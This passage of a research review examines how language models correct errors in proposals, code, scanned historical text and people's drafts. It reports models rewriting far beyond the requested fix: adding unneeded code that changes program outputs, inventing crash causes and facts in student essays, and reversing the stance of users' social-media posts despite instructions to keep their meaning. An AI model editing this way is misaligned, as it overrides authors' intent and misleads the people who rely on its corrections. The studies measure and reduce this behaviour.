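The two methods also work in sequence. Repairing the regenerated DialogSum summaries locally raised their score from 0.826 to 0.836, though the gain on StreamSum was too small to be significant. A corrector could also regenerate a text and then undo the unnecessary changes, which researchers have tried on code.

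### Local edits after a wider check

In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much better results from local edits than from full revision. Their texts were research proposals that described a method correctly but presented it as new, when an earlier paper had already introduced it. Other parts of a proposal often depend on such a claim, because the proposal may go on to list the advantages of the "new" method or explain how it differs from previous work.

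RINI begins with an audit in which a model, GPT-6 Sol, picks out up to five claims, judges whether the proposal presents each as its own, and quotes the passage in the earlier paper that covers it. The audit also examines what the proposal could still claim as new after giving up the original claim. This fallback needs checking because it is often wrong too. When Du and colleagues gave models the earlier paper before the models wrote their proposals, 71 of 175 proposals claimed some other specific contribution, and the same paper already covered 37 of those.

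GPT-6 Sol only then edits the proposal, making at most four replacements. In one case, the proposal claimed to introduce a search method that already existed under the name ColBERT. One edit credited ColBERT, and another turned the method's supposed advantages into questions for the experiments to test. The edits left the method and its evaluation plan unchanged.

The researchers compared RINI with two policies in which the same model rewrote the whole proposal and was told to preserve its content. In Retrieve-and-Revise, the model received the same earlier paper and was told what that paper established. In Self-Revision, it received no new evidence. Five people judged the 1,080 revisions of 360 proposals without knowing which policy had produced them.

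| Judgement | Self-Revision | Retrieve-and-Revise | RINI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful repair, among 240 proposals that needed one | 11.7% | 39.1% | 72.2% |
| Credit only partly corrected, out of 360 | 33 | 126 | 20 |
| New error about credit, out of 360 | 16 | 29 | 0 |
| Technical method fully preserved, out of 360 | 359 | 344 | 358 |

The second row is the most relevant to dependent claims. It covers proposals whose credit was only partly corrected, meaning they acknowledged the earlier paper in one place but kept a conflicting claim in another. More than a third of the Retrieve-and-Revise proposals did this, so rewriting the whole text doesn't guarantee that a model will make it consistent.

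RINI had both an audit and an edit limit, and nobody tested the audit with a model free to rewrite everything. The audit may account for most of the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that local edits are better in themselves.

The size of RINI's lead is also uncertain, because each revision had only one judge. The judges marked 340 originals as needing correction when they compared them with Retrieve-and-Revise's versions, but only 255 from the same set when they compared them with RINI's. Leaving out the proposals with conflicting judgements hardly changed the result. In a smaller check, two reviewers read only the final versions of 30 proposals. They found no remaining problem in 24 of RINI's versions and 19 of Retrieve-and-Revise's, a narrower gap.

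The edit limit also left some errors in place. RINI discarded 67 sets of edits that broke its rules, most often because they would have replaced too much text, and returned the original proposal instead. The original error remained in 44 of those 67 proposals, and these were the only cases in which the judges found that RINI had repaired nothing.

### Finding what depends on an error

A corrector could make a small edit when an error is isolated and rewrite more of the passage only when other claims depend on the error. This requires finding the dependent claims, and Kruthof's benchmark tests how well models do that.

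The benchmark consists of 122 edits to artificial research papers. Each edit changes one fact, and labels mark the other sentences that depend on it, an average of about 16 per edit. The main score is the share of those sentences that the editor updates correctly. A program that changed only the sentences directly stating the edited fact updated 4% of the dependent ones. Find-and-replace across the whole paper reached 75%, because most dependent sentences repeat the number or a standard label for it.

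The remaining sentences, such as "neither tiny nor sprawling", are much harder to update. Five systems built on language models updated between 15% and about 70% of them. The best was a Claude Opus model that rewrote the whole paper, and asking it to plan its changes first lowered its score to 56%. Newer models may well miss fewer, but these results weaken the idea that regenerating a text removes the need to search for claims that depend on the corrected fact, because a model can copy outdated descriptions into the new version.

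The problem is common in real papers too. Kruthof had GPT-5-mini search 199 recent papers about language-processing datasets and benchmarks for descriptions that depend on a number, and it found such descriptions in 37% of the papers.

Another approach is to map the dependencies before editing. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) has GPT-4o split an answer into claims and draw a graph of which claims follow from which. The system can then keep a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it. A corrector could use the same graph to decide how much to change. In Homer's case, the graph would link the number of fingers to both sentences about counting, so correcting the number would mark those sentences for another check. If no other claims depended on the error, changing one word could be enough. But because a model draws the graph, it might leave out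 a link, and the corrector would then miss a dependent claim.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) finds links partly by testing whether one claim logically implies another. This should work for Homer's fingers, but probably not for the arc lamp, because an engineer's name doesn't imply who employed him. In the research agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the early stage of the work. An error's position is an easily checked clue to whether it led to others, because an early mistake has more text after it to affect.

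Once a system has found the part that depends on the wrong fact, it can regenerate only that part. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) prompts a model to recompute a refuted step of reasoning and the later steps it affects. The other steps remain as context, with a warning that they are "not guaranteed facts". In the Homer example, the model would keep the statement that he has two hands and draw a new conclusion from the four fingers on each.

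Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, don't use the map. Their system takes notes as it collects source texts to answer a question. A final call to the model then receives only the question and the sources, so a mistake in the notes can't carry over directly into the answer. In one example, the system had picked the wrong person as the aunt of a medieval earl, but the final call identified the right one from the same sources.

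They compared this with a method that checks and repairs each doubtful step, testing two models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Starting afresh scored 10.6 to 29.1 points higher on word overlap with the correct answer and needed about five model calls per question instead of 35. The final call can't recover anything the search missed. It also has no draft to preserve, because the test questions require short answers.

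## Code repair and scanned text, where the smallest correct fix is known

Zou and colleagues compared local repairs with regenerated summaries, but nobody knew how much of each summary had to change. An edit distance of 0.87 is large, but some of that change was necessary. Researchers who study code repair and scanned text can separate the necessary changes from the rest. They can break a working program in one place, so that undoing the break is a complete repair, or compare a computer's reading of an old newspaper with a careful transcription of the page. They can then count the changes a corrector makes beyond those needed.

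Neither task concerns facts about the world, and the results apply only partly to prose. A program's tests quickly show whether a repair works, whereas a verifier of factual claims is often wrong. The planted bugs are local by design, so these experiments largely avoid the problem of dependent claims. A scanned page has one correct transcription, the words on the paper, while a paragraph with a wrong date has many acceptable corrections, and its author may even welcome some rewording. These tasks can therefore show how much models change unnecessarily and what reduces it, but not how much change a writer should accept.

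### Measuring the surplus

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with solutions and tests. They altered each working solution in one or two places, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" or moving the end of a range by one. They kept a problem only if the altered program failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines, and half of the repairs need a change to a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

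Call the broken program C, the original solution G and the model's repair M. The distance d between two programs is the number of token edits that separate them, divided by the length of the longer one. The excess edit distance is then:

Excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a function of 100 tokens has one wrong token. The known repair has a distance of 0.01. If a model returns 150 tokens that are 60 edits away from the broken version, its distance is 60/150, or 0.40, and its excess is 0.39. RARR's preservation score penalised necessary changes along with needless ones. Subtracting the known repair's distance avoids this. Zhu and colleagues calculate the excess only for repairs that pass the tests, so a model can't score well by leaving the bug alone.

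One function had an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code checks the input, converts data types, handles missing values and resamples a curve, but it passes the same five tests as the one-line fix. Twenty models received the same function, and among those that fixed it on all five attempts, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. The extra code therefore came from how the model tends to edit rather than from the problem.

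### Asking a model to keep the original

The plain request in these experiments ended "Fix and complete my function." A second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible." The table gives results for six of the models, all with reasoning switched on, so they worked through each problem at length before answering.

| Model | Passed, plain request | Excess | Passed, with the added clause | Excess |
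|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.0% | 0.232 | 78.2% | 0.171 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |

Across all 50 settings, which include many models both with and without reasoning, the clause reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points. The excess fell in every setting, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them. So the models could already make smaller repairs. More of the repairs may have worked because a model can't introduce a new bug into code it doesn't change.

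The plain request may make the problem look a little worse than it is, since "complete my function" sounds like an invitation to add things. But that wording doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 added so little when given the same request.

The wording of the clause matters too. With Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, the standard clause lowered the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, and a limit of three changed lines lowered it to 0.024 with hardly any effect on the pass rate. Telling the model to locate the bug before fixing it gave an excess of 0.050 and the highest pass rate of the five prompts, 81.3%. Lee and colleagues likewise found that looking for the error span first produced better edits to news summaries.

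Telling a model to make minimal edits doesn't solve the problem, though. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave every model in its main experiments that instruction, then measured precision, roughly the share of edited lines that a repair needed. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of programs with single-line bugs, but its precision was only 40%. On a harder set with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% with a precision of 60.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85.1% with a precision of 77.8%. Precision was much lower without the instruction, by 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

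Chai and colleagues also let models retry after a failed attempt, and in some runs showed them the test results and error messages. More programs passed, but precision stayed the same or fell because the models mostly responded to a failure by rewriting more. The correction loops for factual claims have the same structure, with a verifier in place of the tests.

Small models may hardly respond to an instruction to keep edits small. When Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, asked DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to repair real Java bugs "with the minimal change", its average edit grew from 142.9 characters to 148.6. It also fixed more bugs, and the extra ones may have needed longer repairs.

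### Reasoning, size and difficulty

Reasoning didn't reliably reduce excess editing either. On problems that a model solved both with and without reasoning, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models Zhu and colleagues compared, but slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7. It also added branches and nesting to GPT-5.5's repairs. When prompted to preserve the original, DeepSeek V3.2 made larger edits with reasoning than without.

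Model size did not reliably predict the excess either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which runs from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally fixed more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Models had their largest average excess, 0.353, when fixing bugs in slices, the expressions that pick out part of a list. They also repaired 87% of these bugs, more than of any other type prone to over-editing, which suggests that models don't rewrite more when a bug is harder. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a small error of this kind makes the surrounding code look unsafe, so the model adds unnecessary protection.

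### What the extra code does

The researchers used GPT-5.5 to classify the extra changes in 530 repairs that worked but changed far more code than necessary. About 64% added defensive checks, and 63% replaced the existing solution with a different one instead of patching it. About 35% changed the program's outputs or side effects.

That last group matters most for correcting prose. In one case, a program recorded measurements of processor use, one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted bugs but also made the program write everything as a single array. The tests passed, but software that read the file line by line would now fail. A fact-checker makes the same kind of mistake if it misses the hint of delay in "did not open until 1934". The figure of 35% is rough, because five models that repeated the labelling agreed only moderately on this category.

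The excess score mostly matched the judgments of three developers, who compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. In 96.9% of the pairs with a clear majority, they chose the repair with the smaller excess as more faithful to the original, and in 94.8% they found it easier to review. The faithfulness question asked which repair better preserved the original implementation, which is nearly what edit distance measures. The agreement therefore supports the score as a measure of preservation, but it isn't independent evidence that smaller repairs are better.

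Yang and colleagues asked three computer scientists the broader question of which of two working repairs was more reasonable. Edit distance in characters predicted their choices well, even where cruder counts of changed lines or tokens gave a different ranking. These judges, too, were told to favor repairs without unnecessary changes.

Edit distance is also safer to use for code than for prose, because a small edit that changes what a program does would often fail a test and be excluded from the calculation. Even so, the known repair isn't always the only good one. In a check of 100 repairs with a high excess, an annotator found that 79 contained needless edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear.

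### How training produces over-editing, and how it can reduce it

Training that rewards only a working result is a likely source of over-editing. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from a score on each. One version of the score counted only whether the repair was correct. The other also gave less credit to larger edits, once enough of the model's attempts at a problem were correct. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were correct, and the percentage that were correct with no more edits than the reference repair. Verilog is a language for designing circuits.

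| Training | Python: correct | Python: correct and minimal | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 60.7 | 57.4 | 36.7 |
| Reward for correctness | 89.8 | 47.4 | 68.4 | 8.5 |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 | 68.1 |

Rewarding correctness alone produced more working repairs but far fewer minimal ones. The model had learned to write correct programs more often, but not to find the fault in the program it was given. Adding the edit penalty reversed the drop in minimal repairs without reducing accuracy. The Verilog result is probably inflated because the training and test programs came from the same collection.

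Zhu and colleagues used a similar reward for Qwen3-4B:

Reward = 0.1 − excess, if the repair passes the tests
Reward = −0.2, if it fails

A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores lower than a broken one. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the known repairs. Both versions were trained on one set of bug types, then tested on those types and 20 new ones. The untrained model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test.

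| Method | Familiar bug types: passed | New bug types: passed | Excess on new types | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The supervised model had learned to reverse particular kinds of damage. On unfamiliar bugs its successful edits were tiny, but more than half of its repairs failed. It had also lost much of its general programming ability. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept its ability to repair unfamiliar bugs and its general programming ability. On real Java bugs, its excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 with almost no change in the pass rate, though it fixed only about 7% of them.

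PURR, the small factual editor that outperformed RARR, also learned by restoring texts that had errors planted in them. The result for code is a good reason to test such an editor on kinds of error missing from its training.

Supervised training can work better if it marks what to keep. PAFT, Yang and colleagues' method, aligns each broken program with its corrected version and finds the tokens they share. During training, a mistake on a shared token counts twice as much as a mistake elsewhere, which teaches the model to copy by default. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on real Java bugs, this extra weight raised the share of bugs fixed on the first attempt from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut the average edit from 111.2 to 80.7 characters. A weight of four made both figures worse than a weight of two, presumably because the model then learned too little about the places that had to change.

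### Larger projects and newer models

The newest models in these studies of small programs are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but several newer generations exist. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on bug reports from real software projects. No minimal repair is known for such bugs, so the researchers took each successful set of changes, reverted one block at a time and reran the tests. A block counted as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

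The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer who had fixed the same bug. Most of the extra lines were new tests and documentation, which a reviewer might well welcome. Of the blocks of actual code in the models' edits, 11% were unneeded on average, compared with about 14% in the developers' repairs. A large edit is therefore not always excessive, and counting lines would have made the models look much worse than they were.

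But the comparison depends on what the tests cover. With additional checks on how each block affected the program's behaviour, the models' lead of 2.3 points became a deficit of 4.5 points. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed, 89% changed what the program did in some situation.

Goel and colleagues then tried to remove the unneeded code after the model had finished, but neither of their methods reliably separated it from the code the repair needed. One method reverted every block that the available tests didn't need. It removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the repairs stopped working. The other, more cautious method was to ask the model to audit its own changes. The model found only 36% of the unneeded code, and 66% of what it picked out was in fact unneeded.

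### Scanned pages

Libraries hold millions of pages that software converted from images into text years ago, often badly. A misread character can become a factual error. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system that called a deposed Visigothic king "Liuva 11" because the scanning software had read the Roman numeral II as an eleven. In the same study, language models used to correct scanned histories of the period often damaged text that was already accurate.

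Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, asked four teams to correct English, French and German texts from the 17th to the 20th century without seeing the page images. The main aim here is preservation, because a historical document is evidence. A model that modernises the spelling or supplies a plausible missing word has altered the source, even if the result reads well.

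The main score compares the corrected text with the reference transcription, character by character:

Error rate = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

H is the number of matching characters, and S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions. A preference score is the share of passages that a system improved minus the share it made worse, so a large gain on a few passages can't outweigh small damage to many. Ehrmann and colleagues mainly wanted searchable text, so both scores ignore capitals and punctuation and miss needless changes to them.

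The uncorrected texts had an error rate of 2.26%. With so few errors, a model that edits freely has many more chances to introduce errors than to fix them.

### Rewriting the text and reverting some of the changes

Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, lets the model edit freely and deals with the damage afterwards. His system, EditVeto, has three steps:

1. A language model reads a whole paragraph or page and writes a corrected version.
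2. A program aligns this version with the scanned text, character by character, and groups the differences into blocks.
3. A much smaller model, the gate, estimates the probability that each block is an improvement. Blocks below a fixed threshold revert to the scanned text.

Suppose the scan reads "tbe publick house" and the model rewrites it as "the public house". The alignment finds two changes, "b" to "h" and the loss of the "k". The gate should keep the first, which repairs a misread letter, and revert the second, which only modernizes the spelling. The output is then "the publick house", a phrase the rewriting model never produced. If the gate rejects both changes, the output is the original scanned text.

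Fonseca Cacho chose this design after testing several ways of using known error locations with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. He took the locations from the reference transcriptions, so they were complete and accurate.

| Method | Error rate | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0275 | 0 |
| Replace each marked span separately | 0.0562 | −0.62 |
| Rewrite a short window around each span, keeping only changes inside the span | 0.0255 | 0.26 |
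| Rewrite the whole text | 0.0247 | 0.42 |
| Rewrite the whole text, then revert changes that don't touch a true error | 0.0229 | 0.65 |

Replacing only the marked words, the strictest form of minimal edit, doubled the error rate. The model received 13,167 spans, each with about 300 characters of context on either side. The system rejected 5,229 of its replies because they were too long or in the wrong format, and another 4,677 repeated the faulty text. Of the 3,261 that changed something, 331 matched the reference. In 970 cases the model returned the span plus the words after it, so those words appeared twice in the result.

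Much of this is trouble following an awkward procedure rather than trouble recognising the right word. The window method avoided the duplicated text and did better than no correction, but worse than the full rewrite. In a small trial with the larger Qwen3-32B, that order was reversed. Full rewrites had an error rate of 0.0284, worse than the 0.0265 of the uncorrected sample, while window repairs reached 0.0258. Reverting the stray changes in the full rewrites lowered their rate to 0.0178. So whether span-by-span editing does worse than a full rewrite depends on the model and the prompt, but reverting stray changes helped with both models.

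How a model produces a correction and how much of it the system keeps are therefore separate choices. A model can write better when it works on the whole text, and the reader can still receive something close to a minimal edit. RARR's size limit was a crude version of this because it accepted or rejected each edit as a whole, whereas EditVeto accepts or rejects each change separately.

Doing this with factual prose would be harder. Repairs to misread letters seldom depend on each other, but a rewriter that changes Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four must also change the conclusion, and reverting either change alone would make the passage contradict itself. A gate for prose would have to keep or revert such changes together. Alignment also helps little if the rewriter has reordered the paragraph, because almost everything then counts as one large change.

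### Who gains from the gate

The real gate must work without the reference. Fonseca Cacho trained it on rewrites by the two Qwen3 models. He applied each change to the scan by itself and recorded whether the error rate went up or down. He then fixed the threshold and ran the gate on the competition's test texts with five rewriters. The last column gives the error rate if the system had kept exactly the changes that help on their own.

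| Rewriter | Error rate: full rewrite | After the gate | With ideal choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0184 | 0.0153 | 0.0134 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0146 | 0.0119 | 0.0095 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned for the task | 0.0140 | 0.0114 | 0.0090 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0158 | 0.0116 | 0.0086 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0149 | 0.0106 | 0.0077 |

All five rewriters improved, including Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-72B, whose rewrites were new to the gate. Mistral-Small-24B made more errors than Qwen3-32B before the gate was applied and fewer afterward. A rewriter that proposes many good changes along with many bad ones can be the better choice if something else removes the bad ones.

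On the cleanest pages, however, nearly all of the gate's benefit came from preventing the model from adding errors. On one set of German books with an initial error rate of 0.0040, Qwen2.5-72B's rewriting tripled the rate to 0.0127, and the gate brought it down to 0.0033.

EditVeto made the best competition entry worse, raising its error rate from 0.0050 to 0.0065. The National Library of France and Mistral AI had trained the entry's model on about 80 billion tokens of historical text, and their system also checked its own corrections and retried the suspicious ones. The gate failed because of the same arithmetic that gave Mulakkayala and colleagues' verifier its low precision. Suppose a gate reverts 80% of harmful changes and 10% of helpful ones. If a rewriter makes 60 helpful changes and 40 harmful ones, the gate reverts 32 harmful changes and 6 helpful ones. If the rewriter makes 90 helpful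 changes and 10 harmful ones, the same gate reverts 8 harmful changes and 9 helpful ones, which makes the text worse.

The gate also raised the error rate of four of the five rewriters on French newspapers, the one test set with no matching development texts. A threshold that suits one rewriter and one kind of document may not suit another, so anyone who uses the gate needs a sample of checked corrections to set the threshold.

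In later tests, Fonseca Cacho retrained the gate and combined four fine-tuned rewriters. The minimum gate score was 0.779 for a change that only one rewriter proposed, but fell to 0.012 if three or four proposed it. The combined system had an error rate of 0.0069, close to that of the competition's second-best run, though he attributes most of the gain to fine-tuning and pooling rather than to the gate. With the newer Qwen3.8-27B, the gate lowered the error rate from 0.0114 to 0.0108. After fine-tuning, that model reached 0.0072 by itself and the gate made almost no difference, although ideal choices among the same changes would have lowered the rate to 0.0052.

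## Editing a person's own draft

There is no correct transcription of a student's essay to compare an edit with, but the student knows what it was meant to say. That removes much of the doubt about whose intent a corrector should respect. Three studies from 2026 tested how well language models preserve an author's meaning when they edit essays, social media posts and encyclopedia entries. The models had to fix grammar, polish a post or make a sentence neutral rather than correct facts, and some of their edits introduced factual errors.

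### Student essays about self-driving cars

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in a piece that could run in a local newspaper, received written feedback from an expert, and revised the draft. The researchers then gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

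The models worked under five instructions: make a general revision, make "minimal" edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it. In the general revisions, pronouns fell by 40% to 60% and adjectives rose by 57% to 90%, whereas the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. Many of the words the models removed were first-person pronouns, so an essay about what the writer had seen and thought became an impersonal report.

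The results for "minimal" edits look almost as bad, with pronouns falling by 31% to 56% and adjectives rising by 40% to 87%. But the prompt for this condition was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which restricts length but not wording. On a measure of how much the mix of words changed from the draft, the students' revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3, while Claude Haiku scored 0.476 under the general instruction and at least 0.570 under the "minimal" one.

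These figures therefore describe wholesale rewriting at a fixed length. They don't measure whether a model would make a minimal edit if asked.

### What a request for grammar changed

The instruction closest to a minimal edit in this study is "Revise this essay for grammar." One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. That reason was already grammatical, but Claude Haiku changed it to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, so the reason now counts against the conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps" and replaced the student's doubts about the cars with optimism, adding that the country should wait until it can introduce them efficiently and "truly reap their advantages".

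Another student began by saying that not having to pay attention while driving "is cool", but that dying because of a computer's mistake is not. GPT-5-mini's grammar edit replaced "is cool" with "sounds appealing". The student judged that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". The edited version says only that they are "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term", and it ends by recommending further careful testing, which the student had not proposed. The student's own revision kept "cool" and the original judgment.

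The same edit made a true sentence false. The student had listed Washington, D.C., Nevada, Florida, Michigan and California as places that were testing the cars. GPT-5-mini's grammar edit called all five of them states, but Washington, D.C. is not a state. Its "minimal" version did much the same.

A third essay opens with a car crash that injured friends of the writer's roommate on their way to a birthday celebration. The draft doesn't say what caused the crash. GPT-5-mini's general revision attributes it partly to "impaired driving judgment". Its expanded version describes the trip as "laughing, distracted, in a rush", as if the writer had been in the car. The grammar edit doesn't change the story. A verifier with a search engine would have little chance of catching these inventions, because the only source is the writer's memory.

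### How far the essay results reach

Abdulhai and colleagues write in their summary that models shift the meaning of a text more than human editors do, "even when prompted only to introduce grammar edits". They measure this shift as the distance between the draft's embedding and the revision's embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts receive similar numbers.

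The next table gives the shifts for two of the models. The researchers used two embedding models, MiniLM and one from Google, whose scales are not comparable.

| Embedding model | Instruction | Expert feedback supplied | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Rewrite to a similar length | Yes | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| MiniLM | Rewrite to a similar length | No | 0.347 | 0.240 |
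| MiniLM | Revise for grammar | No | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Google | Revise for grammar | Yes | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| Google | Revise for grammar | No | 0.012 | 0.013 |

Without feedback, asking for grammar edits shifted the essays only a ninth to a fifth as far as asking for a rewrite. Adding the feedback roughly tripled the shift. The experts had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so their notes conflicted with the instruction to revise for grammar. The model may have added some material in the grammar edits, such as the recommendation of further testing, to address the notes. But the notes don't explain why it swapped the perks and the cons or described Washington, D.C. as a state.

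Embeddings also respond to wording and style, so a large distance need not mean a changed argument. An argument can also change without a large distance. The student who wrote about the crash weighed both sides in the first draft and ended up wary of the cars. The student's revised essay opposed them outright, adding that they would eliminate jobs and make travellers less mindful, but GPT-5-mini's general revision of the same draft supported their "continued development and careful integration". Both versions take a clearer position than the draft did, presumably because the feedback asked for one, but only the student knew which position the essay should take.

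All three models are small and inexpensive, and every essay is about the same subject. Larger or newer models may edit with more restraint. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed the essays' conclusions, but they don't count how often. Their examples show that asking a model to fix grammar can change an essay's argument, though the numbers suggest that asking only for grammar fixes is far safer than asking for a rewrite.

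### Political posts that changed sides

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, counted how often a rewrite took the opposite side from the original post. They had nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families rewrite Twitter posts on six contested topics. Every request told the model to keep the user's voice and meaning while improving the post, polishing it or making it more engaging.

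Five classifiers together scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If the original scores x and the rewrite scores y, the bias of the edit is:

β = y − x

A post that crosses 0.5 has changed sides. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that crossed 0.5 for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | Luna: against → in favour | Luna: in favour → against |
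|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Luna reversed a post's position much less often than Gemma did, but it still turned nearly one in five of the posts against feminism into posts in favour of it. Changes in the other direction were rare.

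Sarcasm accounts for at least some of these reversals. In one post, the author told the United Nations that ice was cracking in summer, called this "SO ALARMING", and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B rewrote the post as a sincere call for climate action, the opposite of the author's view. It also added an announcement of new research on thinning Arctic ice, which the original never mentioned.

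Most people would presumably notice such a reversal and discard the rewrite, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left these cases out of their main analysis. In the remaining posts, Gemma still shifted the average opinion on every topic, against atheism and in favour of the other five. These shifts are easier to miss. One Clinton supporter had asked her campaign to stop sending emails: "I love you, but I need my space." Qwen3-32B's version included "Can't wait to vote for you" and a request for a break from the emails, which made the weary supporter sound eager. The score rose from 0.718 to 0.984, a bias of 0.266.

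A model's stated opinions only roughly predict how it will edit. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was 0.41. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, but tended to push people's posts against it.

The classifiers are the weakest part of this study. They were right about 87% of the Twitter posts overall and 82% of those about feminism, so some of the apparent reversals must be classification errors. Random errors wouldn't produce such lopsided results, but the classifiers might systematically score polite, polished prose as favourable. The score also doesn't always measure an opinion. One person worried about becoming a vicar because people kept asking about it, and the classifiers scored this 0.231 on atheism. After Gemma 3 27B added a request for prayers, the score fell to 0.061, although neither version mentions atheism.

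Asking for a more engaging post also invites bigger changes than asking for a correction does. Every request included the instruction to preserve voice and meaning, so the study shows that the instruction wasn't enough, but it can't show whether it helped.

LinkedIn offered a similar "improve my post" feature for more than two years before replacing it with a proofreader in 2026. If many people use such a feature, it could affect more than the individual authors. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a social network in which 60% of users had Gemma edit their posts and all users' opinions responded to what they read. The average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the bias the edits initially introduced. That figure was not measured on a real network, and it depends on assumptions about how easily people change their minds.

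### Neutral edits that readers preferred

Wikipedia contributors must follow a shared neutrality policy. Among other things, they should avoid stating opinions as facts and prefer nonjudgmental language. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 this policy and 200 passages that Wikipedia editors had already changed to remove bias. GPT-4 revised each passage either directly or after writing a critique of it. In half the runs, the prompt also included an instruction to edit only what was necessary.

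The researchers scored the words GPT-4 removed for precision and recall, using the editors' removals as the reference. Recall averaged 0.79, so GPT-4 usually removed the words the editors had removed. Precision was only 0.37, so most of the words it removed were ones the editors had kept. Neither score counts additions, and GPT-4 added about eight words per passage while the editors added 1.4. In total, GPT-4 changed 13.9 words per passage, compared with the editors' 3.8.

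| Method | Told to edit only what was necessary | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct revision | No | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Direct revision | Yes | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Critique, then revision | No | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Critique, then revision | Yes | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Asking the model to limit its edits raised precision by seven to ten points and lowered recall by the same amount. In the experiments on code, a similar request usually made the repairs smaller and more successful. A planted bug has a definite location, but a model asked to leave most of a sentence alone has to decide which words are biased, and GPT-4 was poor at that. In a separate test of classifying passages as neutral or biased, its best accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

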